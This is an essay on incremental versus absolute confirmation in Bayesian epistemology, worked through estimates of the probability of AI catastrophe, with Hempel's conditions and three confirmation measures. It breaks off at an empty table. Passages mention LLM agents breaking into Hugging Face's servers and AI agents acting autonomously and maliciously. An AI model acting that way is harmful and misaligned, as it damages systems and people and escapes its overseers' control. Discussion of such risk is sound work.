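# Incremental and absolute confirmation in arguments about AI catastrophe

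## Probability, evidence and the two meanings of "confirm"

Philosophers of science use "confirm" in two senses. Evidence confirms a hypothesis *incrementally* if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. Evidence confirms a hypothesis *absolutely* if the hypothesis is probable given that evidence. For example, a footprint of a common size outside a burgled house makes it slightly more probable that a neighbour with that shoe size was the burglar, but it is still very improbable that he was.

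Arguments about whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe depend heavily on this distinction. Each new piece of evidence, such as an incident, an experiment or an argument, can only raise or lower the probability of catastrophe, but the public wants to know how high that probability, informally called P(doom), is. The columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream" after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Working out how new evidence should change such a number takes a little probability theory.

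### Probability as degree of belief

Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since nobody can count how often civilisations that build advanced AI meet with catastrophe. A person who is 80% confident of rain has a degree of belief of 0.8 that it will rain. Bayesian epistemology studies how such degrees of belief should fit together and change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core rules. First, when exactly one of a set of possibilities is true, a person's degrees of belief in them must not be negative and must add up to 1. Second, when the person learns something new, their degree of belief in every possibility it rules out must drop to zero, and the others must grow by the same factor so that the total is 1 again.

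These rules don't settle where the starting probabilities come from, and Bayesians disagree about it. Subjective Bayesians accept any starting probabilities that obey the rules. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The dispute rarely matters in practice for a coin or a common disease, but it matters a great deal for an event without precedent.

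Patrick Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, uses an example to distinguish two kinds of probability. You learn that a coin has either heads on both sides or tails on both sides, and someone is about to toss it. If asked for the probability of heads, you could naturally answer "one half" or "either 0 or 1, but I do not know which". The second answer is about the coin, while the first is about what the available information supports, which Maher takes to be the sense that belongs in a theory of confirmation. He also insists that probability in this sense is more than a report of someone's confidence. People challenged on their claim that a theory is probable have to cite evidence, and proving that they feel confident would be beside the point. Many people who give P(doom) figures admit that their figures don't meet that standard. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently offered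 10–20%, and told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Herb Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The term is confusing because "likelihood" means probability in everyday English. The philosopher James Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), calls this usage unfortunate but by now unavoidable. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning.

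Bayes' theorem connects these quantities, and its most convenient form uses odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The *likelihood ratio*, also called the Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. With H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E, the same equation reads

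P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The odds form of Bayes' theorem follows from the ordinary form, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). The same equation holds for not-H, and dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), so nobody has to estimate how probable the evidence was overall. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x / (1 + x), so odds of 3 become a probability of 3/4.

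If the prior is neither 0 nor 1, a likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. People with very different priors can therefore agree that a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, and even agree on how much it multiplies the odds, but still assign the hypothesis very different probabilities. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the hypothesis is false.

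### A positive test for a rare condition

Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 1,000. A test is positive for 99% of people who have the condition and 1% of people who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. A person with no symptoms tests positive.

The prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 99 gives posterior odds of 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9% (99/1,098).

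Counting people shows why this number is much lower than most people expect. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the condition, and 99 of them test positive. The other 99,900 do not have it, but 1% of them, 999 people, also test positive. Only 99 of the 1,098 positive results are therefore correct. The test is a good one, and a positive result makes the condition about ninety times more probable than it was before, but about ten in eleven of the people who test positive do not have it.

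A second positive result raises the odds by another factor of 99, to nearly 10 to 1, provided that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. The probability is then about 91%. But if whatever caused an error in the first test would also cause one in the second, the second result adds little or no evidence.

Joyce works through a similar case with less extreme numbers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*. In a population where 3% of people use heroin, a randomly chosen man tests positive on a test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. The probability that he uses heroin rises from 3% to 22.7%. Joyce describes the result as "strong incremental evidence" but the total evidence as weak. Psychologists call the usual mistake in such cases the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is how common the condition is to begin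 with. Joyce thinks people commit it because they mistake incremental evidence for total evidence.

### The two definitions

The exact definitions need only one line each.

- E **incrementally confirms** H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).
- E **absolutely confirms** H if P(H | E) is greater than a chosen threshold, which must be at least one half.

Maher defines the terms this way, as do Earman and Salmon (1992) in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, who warn readers in a footnote to distinguish the two carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem* point out that the distinction is essentially the one the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew between "firmness" and "increase in firmness". The threshold for absolute confirmation cannot be below one half, because the same evidence could then make both a hypothesis and its denial count as probable.

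The medical test gives every combination of incremental and absolute confirmation if we add a patient with suggestive symptoms, for whom the prior is 10% instead of 0.1%, and set the threshold for absolute confirmation at one half. The evidence in each row is the same positive result.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Incrementally confirmed? | Absolutely confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without symptoms has the condition | 0.1% | 9% | Yes | No |
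| Person without symptoms does not have it | 99.9% | 91% | No | Yes |
| Patient with symptoms has the condition | 10% | 92% | Yes | Yes |
| Patient with symptoms does not have it | 90% | 8% | No | No |

The row people find strangest is the one where a positive test lowers the probability of good health from 99.9% to 91%. The result is evidence against good health, but good health is still far more likely than disease. Vincenzo Crupi uses a rare disease to make the same point in his entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

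Evidence can confirm a hypothesis in the incremental sense and still leave its probability arbitrarily small. Maher considers the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads on every one of 1,000 tosses. Heads on the first toss doubles the probability of this hypothesis, but leaves it smaller than 1 in 10^300. On the absolute definition, even irrelevant evidence confirms a hypothesis that is already certain, so the fact that it is raining confirms that triangles have three sides.

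Whether evidence confirms a hypothesis, in either sense, depends on something besides the evidence. Absolute confirmation depends on the threshold, so a posterior of 91% passes a threshold of 90% but not one of 95%. Incremental confirmation depends on what you already knew. Maher gives the example of a coin that lands heads on its first toss. If you know that its two sides are the same, the toss conclusively supports the hypothesis that both are heads, but if you know that the coin is normal, the toss doesn't support that hypothesis at all. Philosophers disagree about how to measure the *size* of an increase in probability.

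Maher concludes that the everyday concept of confirmation matches neither definition, though both are probably components of it. People wouldn't say that one toss of heads confirms a run of a thousand, although it raises the probability of the run, or that rain confirms a truth of geometry, although the truth is still probable given the rain. A listener who hears that a finding "confirms" a fear, or "is evidence for" it, has to work out from context which sense the speaker means.

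### What counts as an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause such an event. The definition is loose because people use the term differently. Scribner notes that some people who quote a P(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives a probability of about 50% that "we all die". Tom Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, on a "meaningful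 risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive.

Forecasters have a practical reason to include smaller disasters. Philip Tetlock, who studies the accuracy of expert predictions, asks that a forecast name an objective measure and a deadline so that someone can check it later. Harford notes that this is not fully satisfactory for a prediction that everyone will die, since nobody would be left to check it. Tetlock is now part of the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which a group of language models forecasts AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of 10% of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may carry some information about the larger ones. Harford reports that AIRO puts the probability of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

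Taking account of differences in definition explains some disagreements between forecasts but makes others larger. Human extinction would include the death of a billion people, so a consistent forecaster cannot think extinction more probable than a billion deaths by the same date. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for extinction within a decade, while AIRO's "less than 5%" is for a much less extreme event over a period more than twice as long. Matching the definitions would push these two figures further apart, so the disagreement is real. It is harder to tell whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, really disagrees with other forecasters, because sources describe his estimate differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to him a 25% chance of human extinction and contrasts it with experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and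 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. Scribner describes Amodei's estimate as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which might be much milder than extinction.

How bad an event must be to count as doom is a separate question from how probable it must be to count as absolutely confirmed. With the threshold at one half, most of the figures above are well below it, and Irving's is at it. That is no reason to ignore them. Gowers points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, and this would be true whether the probability started at 60% or at 2%.

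### "This incident is evidence of doom"

Shortly before Hubinger's post, attackers or agents using large language models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harford suggests that the hack is one reason the post struck such a nerve, and Gowers mentions its "more disturbing aspects". Someone who says "This incident is evidence of doom" may mean that AI catastrophe is more probable than it seemed the week before, or that it is probable, given the incident.

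An example with invented numbers shows how the two meanings differ. A sceptic whose P(doom) is 2% judges that a hack of this kind is three times as probable if an AI catastrophe is coming as it is if none is. The hack moves the sceptic's odds from 2:98 to 6:98, which raises P(doom) to just under 6%. A pessimist who starts at 60% and accepts the same likelihood ratio ends at about 82%. Both can sincerely call the hack evidence of doom, but doom is likely only according to the pessimist, who already thought so before the hack.

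The pessimist might instead think that early, visible failures are a little more common in worlds that go on to avoid catastrophe, because they warn people. With a likelihood ratio of 0.8, P(doom) falls from 60% to about 55%. Doom is still more likely than not, even though the incident is evidence against it.

Scribner's article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, and then points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. These statements are compatible because the report's finding is about what present systems can do, while the incidents are a reason to revise one's estimate of what later systems will do. The size of that revision depends on how much more probable such incidents are if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

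## Why raising a probability and making it high obey different rules

Whatever follows from a highly probable hypothesis is also highly probable. But evidence can make a hypothesis more probable while making some of what follows from it less probable. Philosophers took most of two decades to see this difference clearly, because Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap, the founders of modern confirmation theory, each used the word "confirm" for both ideas.

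### Hempel's conditions

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, looked for rules of confirmation that would hold for any subject matter, as the rules of deduction do. He laid down conditions that any acceptable definition of confirmation should satisfy, using entailment rather than probability. One statement *entails* another if the second has to be true whenever the first is.

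- *Entailment condition:* evidence confirms everything it entails. The report that an object is black confirms that it is black or grey.
- *Consequence condition:* if evidence confirms each of several hypotheses, it also confirms whatever follows from them together. When there is only one hypothesis, this becomes the *special consequence condition*: evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything the hypothesis entails.
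- *Consistency condition:* evidence that does not contradict itself never confirms hypotheses that contradict each other.

Hempel also considered the *converse consequence condition*, under which evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails it. Scientists often seem to reason this way, for example when they treat findings that confirm Kepler's laws of planetary motion as confirming Newton's law of gravitation, from which Kepler's laws follow with some additional assumptions.

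Hempel rejected the converse consequence condition because, together with his other conditions, it would make any observation confirm any hypothesis. Suppose someone reports that a certain bird is a raven. By the entailment condition, the report confirms "this bird is a raven". By the converse consequence condition, it also confirms the stronger claim "this bird is a raven, and Hooke's law holds". That claim entails Hooke's law, which describes how far springs stretch, so by the consequence condition the report about the bird confirms Hooke's law.

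Hempel was less sure about the consistency condition. A finite set of measurements fits many curves and seems to confirm each of them, even though the curves contradict one another about the unmeasured points. Hempel admitted that the condition might be too strict but kept it, partly because it limits how strong a hypothesis a given body of evidence can confirm.

### Popper's die

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap took the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis to be the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Karl Popper argued in 1954 that this leads to a contradiction, using coloured counters as his first example and later a die.

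Someone throws a fair die, and you learn only that the result is even. The probability of "six" rises from 1/6 to 1/3, because six is one of the three remaining results, and the probability of "not six" falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The information therefore supports "six" and counts against "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable as "six".

These numbers are consistent, because a probability can fall and still be higher than another that has risen. But if the degree of confirmation is the probability itself, then the information confirms "six", fails to confirm "not six", and yet confirms "not six" to a higher degree. Popper compared this to saying that one object is warm and another is not, although the second is warmer. He suspected that people were confusing a quantity with its rate of change, as early physicists had confused velocity with acceleration.

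A forecast about AI can move in the same way. Suppose that a new finding raises someone's probability of an AI takeover from 5% to 15%. The finding must then be about 3.4 times as probable if a takeover is coming as it is if none is. The probability of no takeover falls from 95% to 85%, so the finding supports takeover, but no takeover is still more than five times as probable.

### Carnap's two concepts

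Carnap answered in the 1962 preface to his second edition, where he distinguished "firmness" from "increase in firmness", his names for absolute and incremental confirmation (quoted in Branden Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*). He admitted that he had both in mind when writing different parts of the book. Fitelson and Hawthorne point out in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* that this explains how he could accept the special consequence condition in one place and reject it in another.

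Fitelson gives another example of Carnap's tendency to shift between high probability and increased probability. Carnap considered assigning every complete description of the world the same initial probability. He rejected this because past observations would then never change the probability of future ones, so nobody could learn from experience. Fitelson finds this an odd objection to a measure of firmness, or how probable a hypothesis is, because the complaint is that evidence never raises probabilities.

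Carnap thought that Hempel had made the same mistake, slipping from one meaning of "confirm" to the other without noticing. Franz Huber quotes his diagnosis in *The Logic of Confirmation and Theory Assessment*. If "confirm" means raising a probability, Hempel's own example of the measurements and the curves refutes the consistency condition, since the same data can raise the probability of several incompatible curves. If it means making a probability high, the condition is plausible.

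### Which rules hold for which concept

Hempel's conditions can be checked against both concepts, with the threshold for "high" at one half or above.

| Condition | High probability | Raised probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence confirms what it entails | Holds | Holds unless the hypothesis was already certain |
| Evidence that confirms H confirms whatever H entails | Holds | Fails |
| Evidence never confirms two incompatible hypotheses | Holds | Fails |
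| Evidence that confirms several hypotheses confirms what they jointly entail | Fails | Fails |
| Evidence that confirms H confirms any stronger hypothesis that entails H | Fails | Fails, with important exceptions |

If the evidence entails a hypothesis, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is 1. The evidence therefore puts the probability above any threshold below 1, and raises it unless it was already 1.

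*Special consequence.* If H entails H*, then H* is true in every possible situation where H is true, and perhaps in others. So H* is at least as probable as H, and if H is above the threshold given the evidence, H* is too.

Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis, however, can lower the probability of a weaker hypothesis that it entails. For example, "six" entails "six or an odd number". Learning that a die roll is even raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3, but lowers that of "six or an odd number" from 2/3 to 1/3, because it rules out the odd numbers. Hájek and Joyce explain in *Confirmation* that this happens when the evidence adds less probability to the stronger hypothesis than it takes from the cases in which only the weaker one is true. Similarly, a finding can make one pathway to AI catastrophe more probable but lower the overall probability of catastrophe by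 making another pathway less probable.

The same evidence can raise the probabilities of two incompatible hypotheses, but it cannot make both higher than one half, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. For example, learning that a fair die landed on an even number raises the probabilities of "two" and "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 each, while those of the odd numbers fall to 0.

Evidence can raise the probability of each of several claims, or make each of them highly probable, without doing the same for what they jointly entail. Suppose you learn that a fair die has landed on an even number. "Two" and "six" both become more probable, but their conjunction is impossible. "Not two" and "not four" each have a probability of 2/3, but "neither two nor four" has a probability of only 1/3. Setting a higher threshold for high probability doesn't remove the problem. In a fair lottery with 1,000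 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, but one ticket is certain to win. A person can therefore be right to find every premise of an argument probable, see that the argument is valid, and still have no reason to find the conclusion probable.

*Converse consequence.* Learning that the throw is even makes "more than one" certain but rules out "three", even though "three" entails "more than one". The principle does hold when someone strengthens a hypothesis by adding a claim unrelated to the evidence. Learning that the throw is even doubles the probability of both "six" and "six, and it will rain tomorrow", although the longer claim remains less probable.

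Hempel's argument about the raven fails at a different step under each meaning of "confirm". If confirming means raising a probability, the report does confirm "this bird is a raven, and Hooke's law holds", because it removes any doubt about the first half. The argument then fails at the last step, from the conjunction to Hooke's law, because the report hasn't changed the law's probability. If confirming means making a claim highly probable, the argument fails earlier, because the report doesn't make the conjunction highly probable unless Hooke's law was already highly probable.

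Huber doubts that Hempel was as confused as Carnap supposed. High probability satisfies the entailment condition and the special versions of the other two, so Hempel may have had only that concept in mind. On this reading, he considered the converse consequence condition because he also wanted confirmation to favour informative theories, and he gave it up when he saw that the two aims conflict. This explains the order of Hempel's argument but fits his examples less well. By his own definition, a report of one black raven and two objects that are not ravens confirms that all ravens are black. Hájek and Joyce think it plausible that a single black raven raises the probability of this generalisation, but implausible that it makes it highly supported. So, roughly as Carnap said, Hempel's rules suit high probability while his examples suit increases in probability.

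### Which concept deserves the word "evidence"

Most Bayesians use "evidence" for whatever raises a probability. One attraction of this usage, as Hájek and Joyce note, is that evidence for a hypothesis is always evidence against its negation. The usage has spread beyond philosophy. On LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years, a commenter in the thread *What do you think?* says that "Bayesian evidence" there means an increase in probability.

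The philosopher Peter Achinstein has argued for decades that neither scientists nor anyone else uses "evidence" to mean whatever raises a hypothesis's probability. Artūrs Logins describes Achinstein's best-known case in *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?* A lottery sells 1,000 tickets, of which John buys 100 and Bill buys one. Before the draw, someone destroys every ticket except theirs, and the organisers draw the winner from the 101 that remain. Bill's chance of winning has risen almost tenfold, from 1/1,000 to 1/101, but John's is now 100/101. Achinstein thinks the destruction of the tickets is plainly evidence that John won, not that Bill did. In another of his cases, a champion swimmer gets into a pool. This makes it more probable that he will drown, but nobody would call it evidence that he will.

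Two principles about reasonable belief underlie these cases. Evidence that a hypothesis is true must be a good reason to believe it, and a good reason to believe one hypothesis cannot also be a good reason to believe an incompatible one. Together they amount to Hempel's consistency condition for two hypotheses, which holds if confirming a hypothesis means making it highly probable but fails if it only means raising its probability. Achinstein therefore requires that the evidence leave the hypothesis probable, but he does not think this is enough and adds a requirement about explanation.

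One version of his complaint goes too far because it relies on the special consequence condition, which is invalid for increases in probability. It claims that if the destroyed tickets are evidence that John won, they must also be evidence that Bill did not, since John's winning entails that Bill lost. On the Bayesian view, they would then be evidence both for and against Bill's having won. But the destruction of the tickets lowered the probability that Bill did not win, from 99.9% to about 99.0%. Raising the probability of a hypothesis always lowers that of its negation, so no evidence can raise both.

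Intuitively, though, the tickets are still not evidence that Bill won. Many Bayesians reply that "evidence" is ambiguous between the incremental and absolute senses. Kenna's *In Defense of Positive Relevance* (2011) distinguishes "some evidence" from "good evidence" and argues that a threshold cannot be part of the meaning of evidence in general. Buying a ticket in a million-ticket lottery does not make it reasonable to believe that you will win. But if the purchase were therefore no evidence at all, it would be as irrelevant to whether you win as the fact that Chianti comes from Tuscany, and it is plainly relevant.

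Kenna's other objection is that evidence often accumulates gradually. Anomalies in Mercury's orbit reduced confidence in Newtonian mechanics long before anyone had reason to abandon it. In an invented case, a hypothesis starts at 0.1%, and three independent reports arrive, each ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Its probability rises to about 1%, then 9%, then just over 50%. With the threshold at one half, only the report that happened to arrive last would count as evidence that the hypothesis is true, although all three were equally strong and the last would not have reached the threshold without the others.

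Logins thinks that the appeal to ambiguity is a mistake. He draws on the linguistics of words such as "tall". A child who has grown is taller than before without necessarily being tall. He suggests that an increase in probability likewise always makes a hypothesis *more supported* than it was, but not necessarily *supported*. On this view, Achinstein is right about the ordinary phrase "evidence that", and the Bayesians are right about the comparison. The comparison is also hard to misread in writing about AI, since saying that catastrophe is better supported than it was last year does not suggest that it is likely.

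Achinstein also argues that evidence need not raise a probability at all. Sherrilyn Roush (2004), in *Positive Relevance Defended*, takes up two of his cases. In the first, the *New York Times* reports that Bill Clinton owns 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and then the *Washington Post* reports the same. Achinstein says that the *Post*'s report is strong evidence that Clinton will win, although it leaves his probability of winning at 99.9%. Roush replies that the probability was already 99.9% only if the *Times* never makes mistakes. If the *Times* is fallible, a second report that might be independent of the first raises the probability, and if it is infallible, the second report is redundant.

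In the second case, David takes a medicine that is 95% effective, and fifteen minutes later takes another that is 90% effective and blocks the first. His chance of recovery drops from 95% to 90%. Achinstein counts the second medicine as strong evidence that David will recover. Roush asks us to imagine a friend who already knows about the first dose and hears that there is new evidence of recovery. When the friend learns what the evidence is, she will be slightly less confident than before, and annoyed that it was described as evidence of recovery.

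Roush concludes that evidence must raise the probability of a hypothesis. Anyone troubled by cases like Bill's ticket can also require that the resulting probability be high, without adopting Achinstein's requirement about explanation. High probability is not enough by itself, because a man's taking birth-control pills would then count as evidence that he will not become pregnant. The combined requirement gives the right result for the pills, the swimmer and the lottery, but the three reports remain a problem because two of them raise the probability without bringing it above one half.

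The statistician Richard Royall avoids much of this dispute by separating three questions: how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, what to believe now, and what to do. A positive test for a rare condition may strongly favour the hypothesis that the patient has it, but what to believe also depends on the prior probability. Whether to treat the patient also depends on the consequences of treating and of not treating, just as a decision about AI policy depends on more than P(doom).

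For Royall, what the evidence supports depends only on likelihoods. He relies on what Hájek and Joyce call the Law of Likelihood, which says that evidence supports one hypothesis more strongly than another exactly when it is more probable given the first than given the second. This keeps disagreements about priors out of the assessment of evidence, but only when both hypotheses are specific enough to give the evidence a definite probability. "No AI takeover" is not specific enough, because it could be true if progress stalled, if governments imposed strict controls, or if advanced systems turned out to be easy to manage, and an alarming incident may be much more probable in some of these cases than in others. The probability of the incident given no takeover therefore depends on how probable each case is, and so on the disputed priors.

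Fitelson also gives up on deriving belief from the evidence relation. Carnap had hoped that if evidence confirms a hypothesis to degree 3/4, a person who knows only that evidence should believe the hypothesis to degree 3/4. Fitelson doubts that anyone ever knows just one thing, and doubts that logic alone could supply prior probabilities. He instead connects increases in probability with *support*. Learning that a randomly drawn card is a ten or a jack raises the probability that it is a face card from 3/13 to 1/2. If you also know that the draw was random, you know that this information supports the hypothesis that the card is a face card. This condition limits how far his principle applies to AI risk, because there is no agreed model of the process that generates the incidents.

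### Why prefer well-confirmed theories?

Choosing a meaning for "confirm" does not explain why confirmation is worth having. In *What Is the Point of Confirmation?*, Huber (2005) asks why anyone should prefer theories that are well confirmed, in either sense, to others.

The traditional justification for absolute confirmation is that it leads to the truth. Huber supports this with a theorem by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir. Suppose a person keeps learning facts that would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. Then, except in a set of worlds to which the person gives probability zero, the probability of each true hypothesis approaches 1 and that of each false hypothesis approaches 0. Someone who accepts whatever is probable will thus end up with the truth. However, the theorem is about the long run, and Huber notes that it covers only theories stated in the same vocabulary as the data.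 The probability of a theory about unobservable causes may never converge to 0 or 1.

Truth alone is also too easy a goal, since "AI will cause a catastrophe this century or it will not" is certain but uninformative. Popper made a similar point against Carnap, that a hypothesis may be highly probable simply because it has little content. He thought scientists look for informative theories that have survived serious tests.

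Incremental confirmation seems to reward both truth and information. Huber shows this by rewriting the simplest measure of an increase, posterior minus prior:

P(H | E) − P(H) = P(H | E) + P(not-H) − 1.

The first term on the right is how plausible the hypothesis is given the evidence. The second is how improbable it was beforehand, which is one measure of how informative the hypothesis is. A bold hypothesis that goes from 10% to 90% gains 80 percentage points, while a cautious one that goes from 85% to 95% gains only 10 but ends up more probable.

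Huber finds that this does not, in general, make incrementally confirmed theories the ones to prefer for anyone who wants informative truths. The preference does work in the long run if confirmation is measured as the difference between posterior and prior. Once the evidence has brought every true hypothesis close to certainty, each has gained nearly 1 minus its prior, so the boldest truths have gained the most. But if we divide each gain by the largest gain possible for that hypothesis, every true hypothesis that was not certain to begin with approaches a score of 1, however bold it was.

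## Three measures of how much evidence supports a hypothesis

Whether confirmation favours bold theories depends on which of several reasonable measures of a rise in probability one uses. In the 1620s some gentlemen in Florence asked Galileo to settle an argument about a horse worth 100 crowns. One man had valued it at 10 crowns and another at 1,000. A priest named Tolomeo Nozzolini thought the higher estimate was the worse mistake, because 1,000 is further from 100 than 10 is. Galileo thought the two mistakes were equal, because each man was wrong by a factor of ten. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi (2010), in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, retell the story because two of the best-known measures of confirmation differ in the same way. One subtracts the prior probability from the posterior probability, and the other divides the posterior by the prior. A third well-known measure divides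 the posterior odds by the prior odds.

### Difference, ratio and likelihood ratio

For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the definitions are:

- **Difference measure:** d = P(H | E) − P(H)
- **Ratio measure:** r = log [P(H | E) / P(H)]
- **Log-likelihood-ratio measure:** l = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

All three measures are positive when the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, zero when it leaves the probability unchanged, and negative when it lowers it. The logarithms make this true of r and l, since a ratio of 1 means no change and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Taking logarithms doesn't change which of two ratios is larger, so it is usually easier to compare the plain ratios.

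The difference measure is the change in a hypothesis's probability, in percentage points. The philosophers John Earman and Ellery Eells favoured it, and *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (Eells and Fitelson, 2000) called it the "most standard measure". It is the natural choice for calculating expected losses, as Gowers did with his 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk. Differences also add up across hypotheses that cannot both be true. Suppose a finding raises the probability of a catastrophe through misuse by three points and lowers the probability of one through power-seeking AI by one point. If at most one of these can happen, the probability that either happens rises by two points.

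The ratio measure, r, is the logarithm of P(H | E) / P(H), which is how many times more probable the evidence makes the hypothesis. John Maynard Keynes used this ratio in 1921, and in 1996 Peter Milne defended its logarithm as "the one true measure of confirmation". By Bayes' theorem, r is also the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E). Since P(E) is the same for every hypothesis, r ranks hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence, as Royall's Law of Likelihood requires. For example, suppose we learn that a die landed on an even number. The hypotheses "six" and "two or four" both guarantee this result, so both double in probability and have the same r. But d is twice as large for "two or four", because that hypothesis was twice as probable before the roll was known.

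The third measure, l, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. Its best-known defenders are the statistician I. J. Good and, more recently, Fitelson. It is also popular in forensic science, where Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), in *The Bayes' factor*, call the likelihood ratio the best measure of the value of evidence. The likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, so anyone who knows a person's probabilities before and after an update can calculate it.

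### Three updates on AI catastrophe

Suppose three people each learn something new about AI and revise their P(doom). The numbers are invented, and the last two columns give the ratios before taking logarithms.

| Update | Prior | Posterior | Difference (for d) | Posterior / prior (for r) | Likelihood ratio (for l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 0.04 | 5 | 5.2 |
| B | 50% | 95% | 0.45 | 1.9 | 19 |
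| C | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 2 | 3.5 |

The order from strongest to weakest is B, C, A by d; A, C, B by r; and B, A, C by l. Update A is the weakest by d and the strongest by r.

The values in the last column depend on how much the evidence multiplies the odds. In B the odds go from 1:1 to 19:1, a factor of 19. In A they go from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of a little over five, and in C they go from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of three and a half. So by l the evidence in A is stronger than the evidence in C, even though catastrophe remains very unlikely in A and becomes more likely than not in C.

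"Stronger evidence" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone names a measure. The people who made updates A and B can agree about every number in the table and still disagree about whose evidence was stronger. The first can correctly say that nobody else's evidence multiplied the probability of catastrophe by five, and the second can reply that this was a rise of only four percentage points.

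This problem arises only when the priors differ. When one person compares two findings that bear on the same hypothesis, starting from the same prior each time, all three measures give the higher score to the finding that leads to the higher posterior. But arguments about AI often compare updates by different people or on different hypotheses, and then the choice of measure can affect which update scores higher.

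Intuition doesn't consistently favour one measure. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 with one from 0.0001 to 0.001. The second is slightly larger by r, since it multiplies the probability by ten rather than nine, but Sober thought the first was obviously the larger change in plausibility. An example by George Schlesinger, discussed in Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, counts against d instead. Engineers believe that a type of aircraft has a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing on any flight, until an inspection reveals a flaw that makes the chance 1 in 100. In a second case, soldiers about to land in gliders behind enemy lines learn that the weather has raised their risk of dying from 26% to 27%. Both risks have risen by about one percentage point, so the increases are almost equal by d. Most people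 would say that the inspection was much stronger evidence of a crash than the weather was of a death, and this is also the result by both r and l.

The measures r and l can also disagree. Roche describes a pair of cases by Glass and McCartney in which evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 1/10 to 19/25 and that of another from 2/3 to 76/77. The first hypothesis receives more support by both d and r. But the second receives more support by l, because the likelihood ratio is 28.5 in the first case and 38 in the second, where the odds rise from 2:1 to 76:1.

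### How the prior limits each measure

A probability cannot exceed 1, so r has a low ceiling when the prior is high. Evidence can multiply a prior of 50% by at most 2, and a prior of 80% by at most 1.25. If evidence proved catastrophe inevitable to someone who already thought it 60% likely, r would be only about 1.67. Evidence that moved someone else from one in a million to two in a million would have a higher r, at 2. The difference measure also has a ceiling, since a hypothesis at 60% can gain at most 40 percentage points. The measure l has no ceiling, because the odds of a hypothesis grow without limit as its probability approaches 1.

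When the prior is very low, r and l are nearly the same, as update A shows. The overall probability of the evidence is then close to its probability if the hypothesis is false, so dividing by either gives nearly the same result.

The earlier case of three independent reports, with two more added, shows how the measures behave as the probability climbs from 0.1%.

| Report | Probability afterwards | Rise in percentage points | Posterior / prior | Likelihood ratio |
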